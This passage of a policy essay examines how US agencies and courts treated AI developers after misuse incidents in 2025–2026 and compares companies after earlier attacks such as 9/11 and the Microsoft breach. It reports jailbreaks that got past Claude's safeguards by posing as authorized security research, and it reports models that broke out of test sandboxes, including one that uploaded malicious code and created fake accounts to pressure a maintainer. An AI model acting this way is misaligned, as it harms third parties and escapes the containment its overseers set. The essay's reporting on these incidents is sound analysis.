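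Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon came before the GTG-1002 campaign, and no later contract is publicly linked to the campaign. The company's dispute with the Pentagon was also unrelated. More than a year after the attack, there is no public sign that it made Anthropic a national-security partner or strengthened an existing partnership. Agencies might have begun secretly exchanging intelligence with the company, but the dispute makes that harder to believe, at least for the Pentagon.

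The blame prediction did no better. No agency is known to have canceled a contract or imposed a penalty because of the campaign, though some outsiders blamed the company. The director of Consumers' Research, a conservative nonprofit, said Anthropic should spend less time on "woke" AI and more on protecting customers from China, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*. Courts have until late 2028 under the 36-month limit set earlier, but a lawsuit would probably require one of the anonymous victims to identify itself.

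### When the culprit is a criminal

Three months earlier, in August 2025, Anthropic had reported another serious misuse of Claude Code, in which a criminal stole data from at least 17 organizations, including health-care providers and emergency services, and demanded ransoms. That case appears closer to the hospital story than espionage is, but it led to nothing like the December hearing. The criminal directed the work much more closely than GTG-1002's operators did, so the muted reaction could reflect the absence of a foreign state or the smaller role of the AI.

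A case from June 2026 helps a little, because the AI again did nearly all the work. *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif, 2026) describes an investigation by the security group OALABS Research. A young man from Ethiopia took over other people's servers and ran Claude and OpenAI's Codex on them. Giving them short, misspelled instructions, he got into data from at least 14 companies and tried but failed to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency. The researchers identified him because he had also asked Claude to edit his résumé.

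This case arguably reflects worse on the developers than GTG-1002 does. The man had no state backing and little skill, and he got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to be doing authorized security research, much as the Chinese group had. Claude also estimated how much money he could make from his targets. The owner of a hijacked server reported the case to the researchers, whereas Anthropic had caught GTG-1002 itself. Magaziner could have used all of these facts in December.

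Kashif mentions no reaction from Congress or any agency, and there was no hearing comparable to the one on GTG-1002. The lack of a foreign enemy may explain that, but so may the small losses and Washington's focus that month on the export controls on Anthropic's newest models. Such cases had also become less novel. Anthropic's misuse report for September 2026 covers more than 30 groups, according to an online catalogue of research on malicious software.

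Officials neither embraced the developer nor blamed it much after either criminal case. Tumbler Ridge also involved no foreign state, but people died there, and Canadian ministers reacted much more strongly.

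## What happened in 2026 when the developers themselves were blamed?

In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to switch off its two newest models, although nobody is known to have harmed anyone with them. Over the following three months, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google acknowledged that their models had broken into real companies' systems during tests. Neither episode involved a successful outside attacker, so officials had only the developers to blame. If agencies and developers become closer mainly because they share an enemy, these events should have made them less close.

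### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to vetted organizations in Project Glasswing. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards.

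Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way around them and told the company. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else. They sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's best models.

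The next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. At 5:21 p.m. the company received an export-control directive, a Commerce Department order that prohibits providing a product to foreign persons without a license. It covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had turned both models off for everyone.

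Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that when Amodei realized what the letter meant, he phoned the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who confirmed that the goal was to take the models offline. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the government's action the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

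### "Recklessness"

A senior official blamed the order on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The official objected to the company's behavior that Friday as much as to the model. By the official's account, Anthropic did not take the request seriously and said that Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. Another official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Officials had also told Anthropic beforehand that this release would be the first test of the June 2 executive order, so they probably expected the company to cooperate.

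People close to Anthropic dispute most of this. They told Fox Business that there was no retreat, that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that the first call contained only a request to take Fable 5 down, with no details. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter did not explain the security concern. It said it had seen evidence only of a narrow bypass, and that other public models could produce the same results without one. It argued that no frontier developer could release a new model if the government held everyone to this standard. The company did accept that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

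The two accounts can both be true. Anthropic's side says it never refused to fix anything, while officials complain mainly that it would not take the model down. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had tried and failed to get a pause before sending the letter. The company was willing to repair the safeguards but thought the flaw too minor to justify a recall.

Anthropic seems to have been right about the flaw. Cybersecurity experts wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same weakness, and Anthropic later found that even its small, older models could match the most worrying result in Amazon's report. But Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the stronger model. That is hard to reconcile with CAISI's tests of the original and repaired safeguards, which, according to Anthropic, found both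 extraordinarily strong. Officials had to decide on Friday afternoon, before most of this testing, and a developer that disputes a warning in the first few hours can look reckless even if it is right.

The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because Congress never designed export powers for models that people use over the internet. Anthropic nevertheless chose to negotiate.

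### What Anthropic promised

By Sunday, senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington. They hoped to show that the company had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA wanted more, a US official told Axios. Cofounder Tom Brown went through the model's behavior under stress line by line with government specialists. The White House science office, the national cyber director and the Treasury also joined, and one person involved thought the government had brought in far more agencies than a single technical problem would normally need.

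On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also rejected harmless programming requests more often.

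Lutnick's letter gave three conditions, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic had to look for security risks and deal with them, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could bring the controls back if the company broke its word or circumstances changed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out what the company offered in more detail:

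1. Before it broadly releases a model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, government partners will get early access to the model and its safeguards. They can test both, with Anthropic's technical staff working alongside them.
2. The company will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the government and share its new safeguards for independent testing. It will show officials its threat-intelligence reports before publication and join the clearinghouse for software flaws.
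3. It will set up teams to work on shared government priorities, provide a "significant" amount of computing power for government testing and research, and lend its expertise in safety and in attacking its own models.
4. It will work with the government and other developers toward a common, voluntary standard for security and evaluation, and contribute tests and tools.

Anthropic described the list as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so not all of it was a concession. Early access to models already existed, but the dedicated teams, the computing power and the early look at threat reports appear to go further. In December 2025, senators wondered when Anthropic had told the government about the Chinese campaign. They would have had less reason to wonder if the second commitment had been in place.

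In return, Anthropic got its products back. Neither Lutnick's conditions nor Anthropic's list requires any agency to share secret information with the company, although the clearinghouse could carry warnings in both directions. The agreement looks more like closer supervision than partnership, because the government can switch off Anthropic's main product. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce and points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that few investors would want shares in a company feuding with the government.

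### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Anthropic had already been punished once that year, for reasons unrelated to hackers. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the history. American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national-security work. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance. This work, the clearance, and the July 2025 contract made Anthropic a national-security partner in most of the ways that matter, without the need for a misuse attack.

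In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon insisted on a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law had not been written with AI in mind. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that no supplier would have a veto over the department.

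On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. On February 27, before the deadline passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth then announced the label, which the government had never before applied to an American business, and barred defense contractors from dealing with Anthropic.

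The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the results conflict. On August 27 the California judge ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing them and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. In its risk assessment, the Pentagon had relied on the idea that Anthropic could access Claude after installing it on a secure system, but the government backed away from this claim when the evidence showed that Anthropic could not.

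On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to prevent the department from doing work it considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The court had refused to suspend the designation in April because it thought one company's financial losses mattered less than the danger of judges managing the military's choice of AI during an active conflict.

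On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude. By September, it was close to moving all its classified AI work to other suppliers, Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

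### Did the quarrel cause the June order?

Some people suspected, with good reason, that the export controls were a second punishment for the same offense. Herrera and Nolan report that the Pentagon fight had deepened the hostility toward Anthropic among Trump's technology officials. Only Anthropic received an order, although experts said its rivals' models had the same weakness. The California ruling also found that officials had used a national-security power to make an example of the company in February, so it is reasonable to doubt the explanation they gave in June.

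But relations had been improving since April, when Anthropic consulted the security agencies about who should get Mythos. Bessent had worked with the White House chief of staff to bring the company back into favor. The complaint in June came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had no obvious reason to side with the Pentagon. Commerce ran the technical talks, and the NSA was the only part of the Defense Department known to have joined them.

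The published terms are even harder to explain as revenge. During the 18 days it kept Anthropic's most valuable products off the market, the administration could have demanded that the company allow the two military uses it had refused. Neither Lutnick's reported conditions nor Anthropic's commitments mention those uses.

The government also restrained OpenAI, which had no such quarrel. At the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners and postponed the public launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had sat beside Trump at the G7 summit that month, said the process wasn't "optimal". This evidence is helpful but not decisive, because OpenAI received a request rather than an order like Anthropic's, and officials who had just stopped Fable 5 would have looked partisan if they had let a comparable model through.

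Anthropic and the administration also disagreed about who could use Mythos. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarize, the administration had approved a list of 111 trusted organizations, many overseas, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A person close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The NSA was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, so Amazon's discovery may have given some officials an opportunity to get controls they already wanted.

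The dispute over access explains the order better than the dispute with the Pentagon over weapons does, though the Pentagon dispute probably still affected how officials behaved. They went from a first warning to a license requirement in one afternoon, and they might have given a company they trusted the weekend to respond.

### Models that broke out of their tests

The summer's other incidents began in July, when OpenAI breached Hugging Face. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

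Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) found that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reported that Meta had confirmed a similar break-in. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

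A developer has fewer excuses here than after a misuse attack. It built the model, chose the test and was responsible for containing the model, and it cannot blame a criminal for deceiving it. But these companies reported embarrassing events that outsiders might never have traced to them, and heavy penalties could make the next company slower to report.

A government tester, UK AISI, had a similar accident in July. It was running a test with internet access on and the safeguards against hacking off when Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted, and Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". An agency that has had such an accident is badly placed to accuse a developer of carelessness, so joint testing may protect developers from some official blame.

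### Public inquiries and private talks

Members of Congress responded to the break-ins with inquiries and calls for liability. The proposals include the AI Kill Switch Act and the draft SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

Such a law would fill a gap. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly covers people who break into computers intentionally, and no developer had wanted its model to enter a stranger's network. A victim could sue for negligence, with one advantage over the patients in the hospital story: no criminal stands between the developer and the damage. But American courts often reject negligence claims between strangers when the loss is purely financial, and a company that spent a week checking its servers might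 have no other kind of loss. Under the draft bill, a developer could owe compensation for an accident without being a partner or an enemy of any agency.

The White House, meanwhile, was holding confidential safety talks with the same companies. On August 27 the developers published an open letter urging a surge in cyber defense. The letter helped the companies by directing attention to weak defenses everywhere and away from their own mistakes. It may also have been right, since a model that can break into a company by accident shows how much damage a criminal could do with it on purpose, and defenders need similar tools. Still, the letter is better evidence of what the developers wanted than of how officials regarded them, because an open letter doesn't commit any agency to a contract or to sharing its secrets.

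The confidential talks are better evidence, because they show that the White House kept working with the developers while legislators were criticizing them. The talks could have involved real exchanges of intelligence, or mostly warnings to the companies to control their models. The Accord that followed in September was closer to the second. The break-ins also did not stop OpenAI's military business. ChatGPT's long-planned launch on GenAI.mil went ahead less than six weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach.

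The most striking overlap is in the California ruling, issued the same day as the open letter. While government lawyers were defending the ban on Anthropic, other officials were discussing with the company how they might use Mythos in sensitive work. The judge treated this as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage. It also shows that one department's anger may do little to restrain others that want a particular model.

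### Do closer ties need an outside culprit?

In June 2026, officials accused the developer of recklessness, with no attacker to blame. Within three weeks, it had promised them more access, more information and its own staff, so closer ties don't require an outside culprit. The Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 suggests that an outside culprit isn't enough to produce them either. Officials then had a foreign enemy to blame and were happy to praise the same developer, but no new contract or exchange of secrets is publicly linked to the campaign.

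Supporters of the partnership prediction could answer that there was an enemy in June too, because officials feared what foreign hackers might do with Fable 5. On the day Lutnick lifted the controls, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the abilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. The objection is fair, but if fear of an attack is enough to draw the agencies closer to a developer, then each stronger model will do so whether or not anyone misuses it, and an actual attack would matter less than the prediction assumes.

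A better defense is that who gets blamed affects what kind of relationship develops. Officials fighting a common enemy have a reason to tell the company what they know, while officials who think the company is the problem have a reason to inspect it and give it orders. The June settlement fits this idea, since almost all the obligations fell on Anthropic. The 2025 campaign doesn't show that a common enemy leads officials to share information, because there is no public sign that agencies gave Anthropic intelligence then, either.

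Anthropic's experience also suggests that a developer can lose a partnership more easily over who controls the military's use of its models than over safety. Anthropic kept its Pentagon contract after Chinese hackers misused Claude, but lost it after refusing two military uses. The export controls, which were a response to safety concerns, ended after 18 days, while the Pentagon's ban was still in force in November.

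## What happened to private companies after earlier attacks?

No known AI-assisted attack has been as serious as the one in the hospital story, so some of the evidence has to come from other industries. Several major attacks since 2001 have involved private companies as tools of the attackers, as victims or as suppliers of help afterwards. Enough time has passed to see how agencies, Congress and the courts treated six of these companies, or in some cases whole industries, over roughly the next three years.

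### Airlines and their screeners

On September 11, 2001, hijackers used four American and United Airlines passenger planes as weapons. The airlines were victims of the attack, but they also had some responsibility for it. Airlines had to screen their own passengers, and most hired private security firms to do it, according to *Aviation Security* (Rabkin, 2004), GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee. When undercover federal agents tested the checkpoints in 1978, screeners missed 13 percent of the dangerous objects. They missed 20 percent in 1987 and did worse still in the late 1990s, when the tests became more realistic. GAO blamed low wages, rapid turnover and poor training, among other things. The airlines had chosen these firms and agreed what to pay them.

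Congress nevertheless rescued the airlines and replaced the screeners. Eleven days after the attacks, President Bush signed a law that gave airlines $5 billion in compensation. The law also provided up to $10 billion in federal credit, according to *Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act*, a summary by the law firm Kreindler. It limited the airlines' liability for the attacks to their insurance coverage. Victims' families could claim from a federal fund if they gave up the right to sue the airlines, and 97 percent of the families of the dead did.

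GAO's *Aviation Assistance* (2003) reports that the government paid out $4.6 billion in compensation and that the major carriers recovered about 73 percent of the losses they had claimed. Insurers had meanwhile raised the major carriers' annual premiums for war and terrorism coverage from about $12 million to more than $700 million, so the Federal Aviation Administration began to insure airlines itself, extending $113 billion in coverage to 71 carriers.

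Part of this money compensated airlines for losses the government itself had caused by ordering all flights grounded. The law also covered the drop in business through the end of the year. An AI developer could make a claim like the first only if the government had switched off its product, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026. American Action Forum's *Evaluating Assistance to the Airlines* puts the total aid at nearly $7 billion in grants and loan-guarantee disbursements. US Airways and United still filed for bankruptcy in 2002, United days after a federal board refused to guarantee a $1.8 billion loan.

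The airport screening firms fared much worse. In November 2001, Congress ordered a federal takeover of their work, and within a year the new Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had its own screeners at all but five commercial airports. Victims' families also sued two of the firms, Argenbright and Huntleigh, according to Government Executive (2003). Huntleigh sued the government for the value of its lost business, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2008 that the government owed it nothing.

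The screening firms had a poor record, but their responsibility for September 11 is less clear. The 9/11 Commission found that federal rules at the time allowed passengers to carry knives with blades shorter than four inches, so a competent screener might have let some of the hijackers' weapons through. The federal takeover of screening didn't clearly improve detection. Rabkin reported that private screeners at the five airports that still used them and federal screeners elsewhere did about equally well in later covert tests, and that both had weaknesses. The tests were not a representative sample, and both groups had to follow the same TSA procedures, which may explain the similarity. From November 2004, airports could apply to bring private contractors back (GAO 2004).

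The airlines gave up screening, which they had done badly and cheaply, but the law still made them pay TSA what they had spent on it in 2000. GAO's *Aviation Fees* (2005) estimated that the main screening costs that year were about $448 million, $129 million more than the airlines had reported and paid.

An AI developer usually runs its own monitoring and account checks, so the hospital story has no obvious equivalent of the screening firms. Officials would find it harder to rescue the company while blaming a contractor. Officials could still take over part of the work, for example by requiring a government body to approve customers who want a model with fewer restrictions.

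### Telephone companies

After September 11, the government wanted the telephone companies' help because they owned the networks that carried the calls, though nobody seriously blamed them for the attacks. In October 2001 President Bush secretly authorized the NSA to intercept some international communications of people in the United States without a court order, and to collect records of domestic calls in bulk. According to a draft report by the NSA's inspector general, leaked in 2013, two companies contacted the agency after the attacks to ask how they could help.

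This was a national-security partnership in almost every sense, and it formed within weeks. It depended on secrecy, outlasted the emergency and gave the agency something it could not have built for itself. The companies were also paid. According to budget documents published by the Washington Post in 2013, the NSA expected to spend $278 million that year on access to major telecommunications companies' networks, although much of that may just have covered the companies' costs.

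The New York Times revealed the warrantless interception in December 2005, and USA Today described the collection of call records in May 2006. These reports led customers to file dozens of lawsuits. Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, gave the plaintiffs documents about a room in San Francisco where, he said, equipment copied internet traffic for the NSA. In 2006 a federal judge rejected state secrecy as a reason to dismiss the main case against AT&T.

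Congress ended these lawsuits with the FISA Amendments Act of 2008. The attorney general could certify either that a company had given no help, or that the president had authorized the program it helped with and officials had told the company in writing that the program was lawful. A judge then had to dismiss the lawsuit if substantial evidence supported the certification, even if the public never saw that evidence. A judge dismissed the cases in 2009, and an appeals court upheld the companies' immunity in 2011.

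The Senate Intelligence Committee had defended the idea in a 2007 report. It argued that the companies had relied in good faith on written assurances from senior officials, and might refuse to help in future if they had to defend themselves in court. Opponents replied that large companies have lawyers who can interpret a surveillance statute, and that immunity would prevent any court from deciding whether the program had been legal. The committee's concern about cooperation was reasonable, but its argument would excuse companies for complying with almost any request that came with an official letter.

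One company, Qwest, seems to have refused NSA requests. Its former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, said he turned them down because he thought they were illegal, and that the agency withheld valuable contracts in return. He dated the first request to February 2001, before the September 11 attacks. Nacchio made the claim about contracts while fighting insider-trading charges, on which a jury convicted him in 2007. No court decided whether the claim was true.

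The most important detail for AI developers is that the immunity covered only lawsuits over the help the companies gave the government. It would not have protected them against a claim that their carelessness had made an attack possible. After an attack on hospitals, Congress might well protect a developer that gave its users' conversations to the FBI without a warrant, and still let the patients' families sue the developer over its safeguards. Congress also took almost seven years to grant the immunity, so a test that tracked the companies' legal exposure for three years would have missed it.

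### The SAFETY Act

In November 2002, Congress passed a more general kind of protection for companies that sell defenses against terrorism. Some had told legislators that they were afraid to sell their products in case one failed during an attack and the lawsuits ruined them. The SAFETY Act, part of the law that created the Department of Homeland Security, lets the department approve a product or service in advance at one of two levels:

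- *Designation* limits the seller's liability to an amount of insurance that the department sets, rules out punitive damages and sends all claims to federal court.
- *Certification* adds a presumption that the seller has a complete defense. A plaintiff can overcome it only by showing that the seller committed fraud or willful misconduct when it gave the department information about the product.

Approved products and services have included the National Football League's guidelines for stadium security, and in 2015 the cybersecurity company FireEye won certification for two of its products. The protection applies only if the secretary of homeland security declares the event an act of terrorism. The statute defines such an act broadly, as an unlawful act that harms people or property in the United States and uses means intended to cause mass destruction, injury or other loss. It doesn't require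 a political motive, so the secretary could in principle apply the definition to an extortion gang's attack that shut down hospitals.

The SAFETY Act's most prominent test followed a shooting in Las Vegas in October 2017, when a gunman fired from a hotel owned by MGM Resorts into a concert crowd and 58 people died that night. The concert's security contractor had a SAFETY Act certification, and in 2018 MGM sued more than a thousand victims to establish that the act protected MGM too. The Department of Homeland Security had not declared the shooting an act of terrorism, and had never made such a declaration for any event. The lawsuits caused an outcry, and MGM later agreed to a settlement of up to $800 million without any court ruling on its argument.

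A developer could probably seek approval for an AI system that looks for intruders on hospital networks. The act covers products designed or adapted to prevent terrorism or limit its damage, so it would help much less with the general-purpose model that the attackers had used. A developer that sold both could be well protected against claims over the defensive system but fully exposed to claims over its main product. Of the three kinds of protection Congress created after September 11, only the limit on the airlines' liability applied to claims that a company's own carelessness had helped the attackers.

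### Google and the NSA

On January 12, 2010, Google announced that hackers in China had broken into its network, stolen intellectual property, and tried to read the email of Chinese human-rights activists. Google earned some goodwill by disclosing the attack when most other targets kept quiet.

The NSA's general counsel drafted a cooperative research agreement within 24 hours of the announcement, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by EPIC, a privacy group that later sued the agency. *Google Taps NSA for Cyber Defense* (Musil) cites a Washington Post report that the arrangement would let the two sides share information without breaking Google's privacy policies or the law. Google declined to comment. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said companies often asked the NSA to look at their code (IAPP 2010), so the arrangement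 may have been fairly routine.

Outsiders have never learned much more. EPIC asked for records of any agreement under the Freedom of Information Act, and the NSA would neither confirm nor deny that any existed. A federal appeals court sided with the agency. Judge Brown's opinion in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Agency* (2012) held that a relationship with any private company is an NSA activity whose existence the law keeps secret, regardless of who had contacted whom. Brown added that companies might hesitate to approach the agency if a records request could expose them.

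The same rule would apply to an AI developer. A company could ask the NSA for help right after an attack and work with it for years, and the agency would not have to confirm or deny it. But the rule also makes it easy to imagine partnerships that don't exist, because the agency can give the same response whether or not there is one.

Google's visible gains were modest. In December 2010 the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, chose Google's email for its own staff. The contract was worth about $6.7 million and had no known connection to the intrusion. That year Google also stopped censoring its search results in mainland China and left the search market there. It gained more from rebuilding the systems that check users' identities after the intrusion, work that a federal review board praised 14 years later.

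In October 2013 the Washington Post reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA and its British counterpart had secretly tapped the private links between Google's data centers abroad. Google's chief legal officer said the company was outraged. An agency that helps a company against foreign hackers may still want the company's data, which for an AI developer includes the private conversations of hundreds of millions of people.

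### Microsoft

Security companies link the group that attacked Google to a break-in at Microsoft in 2023. Chinese hackers stole a digital key that Microsoft used to sign the tokens that prove a user has logged in. They used it to forge tokens and read email at 22 organizations, including the email of the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the American ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft was a victim of the theft, but the hackers also used its technology to attack its customers.

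The Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of officials and private experts under the Department of Homeland Security, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. The board gave seven reasons. Microsoft had made a series of avoidable errors, and a customer had to tell it about the theft. It lacked protections that other cloud companies had. It had failed to notice a hacked laptop at a company it had bought, and Russian hackers later got into its executives' email. It had also left a mistaken account of the theft on its website for six months. Finally, the board thought a company with such important products should meet the highest standards.

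Some of the errors were very basic. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. It had been replacing such keys by hand, but it stopped after this caused a large outage and never finished a system to replace them automatically. The key was supposed to work only for consumer accounts, but another flaw let it also open government email. Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had got the key.

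The government also needed Microsoft's help to investigate. The FBI told the board that the company had been critically important to its understanding of the attack, and Microsoft gave the bureau a list of the affected accounts. CISA tried to reproduce the hackers' method but couldn't forge a token without the stolen key. Microsoft put off contacting CISA until it was more certain of the facts. An agency investigating misuse of an AI model would similarly depend on the developer's logs, and would have the same reason to resent being told late.

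The board could make recommendations but could not fine anyone. It urged Microsoft to consider holding back new cloud features until it had improved security, and to stop charging extra for detailed security logs. The State Department had noticed the hackers only because it paid for a premium license that included those logs. The Commerce Department did not have that license, so it could not reconstruct what the hackers had done earlier.

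In his testimony to Congress, *Microsoft’s Work to Strengthen Cybersecurity Protection* (2024), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised and promised to make security part of employees' performance reviews. Members also asked him about the makeup of the board, according to The Record. Microsoft's defenders could object that the board's deputy chair had cofounded CrowdStrike, a competitor. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the board's members, along with those of the department's other advisory committees.

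Microsoft's federal business continued to grow, partly because of the 2020 SolarWinds campaign. Russian hackers exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product during the campaign, which reached several federal agencies. When President Biden asked technology companies for help in 2021, Microsoft promised $150 million in technical services and offered agencies its premium security license free for up to a year. Former sales staff told ProPublica that the company expected agencies to find it too costly to leave afterwards. By 2023, all the Defense Department customers that took the offer, including every branch of the military, were paying for the license.

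Several experts told ProPublica that the offer had avoided competitive bidding and might have broken procurement law. Microsoft replied that it had answered an urgent request from the administration and that agencies were free to buy elsewhere. The Pentagon's technology chief at the time said the department chose the products because it knew they worked. Both explanations are plausible, since the premium license had allowed the State Department to catch the hackers in 2023. Companies also make such offers without an attack, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in August 2025 when they offered federal agencies their products for $1.

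The board's report did not reverse this trend. In May 2024 two senators, a Democrat and a Republican, accused the Pentagon of "doubling down on a failed strategy" by increasing its dependence on Microsoft. In September 2025, GSA announced a government-wide discount agreement with Microsoft that it said could save $3.1 billion in the first year. Agencies with the premium license could get Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, free for up to 12 months.

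In May 2026, the Pentagon set up an agreement worth an estimated $9.69 billion for Microsoft licenses and cloud subscriptions, with Dell as the reseller. The Department of War's *Contracts for May 27, 2026* (2026) attributes the agreement's scope partly to the department's "existing reliance on Microsoft products". The Air Force ordered $1.44 billion of software under the agreement without competition, according to AFCEA's *Air Force Awards Contract to Dell Federal Systems*.

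These figures exaggerate Microsoft's gains. GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon Targets ‘License Sprawl’ With $9.69B Microsoft Contract* reports that officials said they were combining existing agreements and expected to save $422 million a year. The military would have needed Windows and Office even without the 2023 breach. A rival reseller also sued, complaining that the government had revealed only after the award that it would accept nothing but Microsoft products (Bloomberg Government's *Dell Lacked Eligibility for $11 Billion Cloud Award, Says Suit* (2026)). So the breach probably didn't win Microsoft any business, but the company had also lost hardly any by 2026, even though a government board had blamed the breach on its avoidable errors two years earlier.

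### USIS

USIS, a Virginia company, had a very different experience. It was the largest private firm doing background checks for security clearances, mostly for the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). In August 2014 it disclosed that hackers had broken into its network, exposing the files of about 25,000 Homeland Security workers. New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) reported that the company called it a "state-sponsored attack".

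OPM ordered USIS to stop work on August 6. On September 9 it told the company that it would not renew the contracts, a decision that affected 3,000 employees, according to The Washington Times (2014). USIS's parent company filed for bankruptcy the following February, six months after the stop-work order.

The breach followed several other problems at USIS. The company had vetted Snowden before he leaked the NSA's secrets, and Aaron Alexis before he killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013, though OPM said the check on Alexis had met its standards. The most damaging accusation came from the Justice Department, which had sued USIS, accusing it of submitting as many as 665,000 incomplete background checks to meet deadlines (Government Executive's *Ex-Employees of Bankrupt Security Clearance Firm Aim to Resolve Some Unfinished Business* (2015)). Officials therefore had several reasons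 to drop the company, and the breach may mainly have given them an opportunity to do so.

OPM also had other firms to turn to. It relied mainly on three contractors, USIS, CACI and KeyPoint, and had more than 2,500 investigators of its own, according to a staff report by the House Oversight Committee Democrats (2014). Government Executive's *OPM Terminates Controversial Background Check Contractor* (2014) reported that OPM moved USIS's work to other contractors and federal staff. Government auditors later found that the backlog of investigations had grown from about 190,000 in August 2014 to more than 710,000 in early 2018, though the loss of USIS was only one cause.

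OPM kept KeyPoint even though hackers had broken into that company too. OPM announced the breach in December 2014 and said it might have exposed the records of more than 48,000 federal workers. The next June, OPM's director told Congress that hackers had used a KeyPoint employee's login to get into the agency's own network, from which they stole the records of more than 21 million people. OPM had no comparable fraud case against KeyPoint, and after dropping its largest contractor it would have struggled to manage without another. There is no way to tell which of these mattered more.

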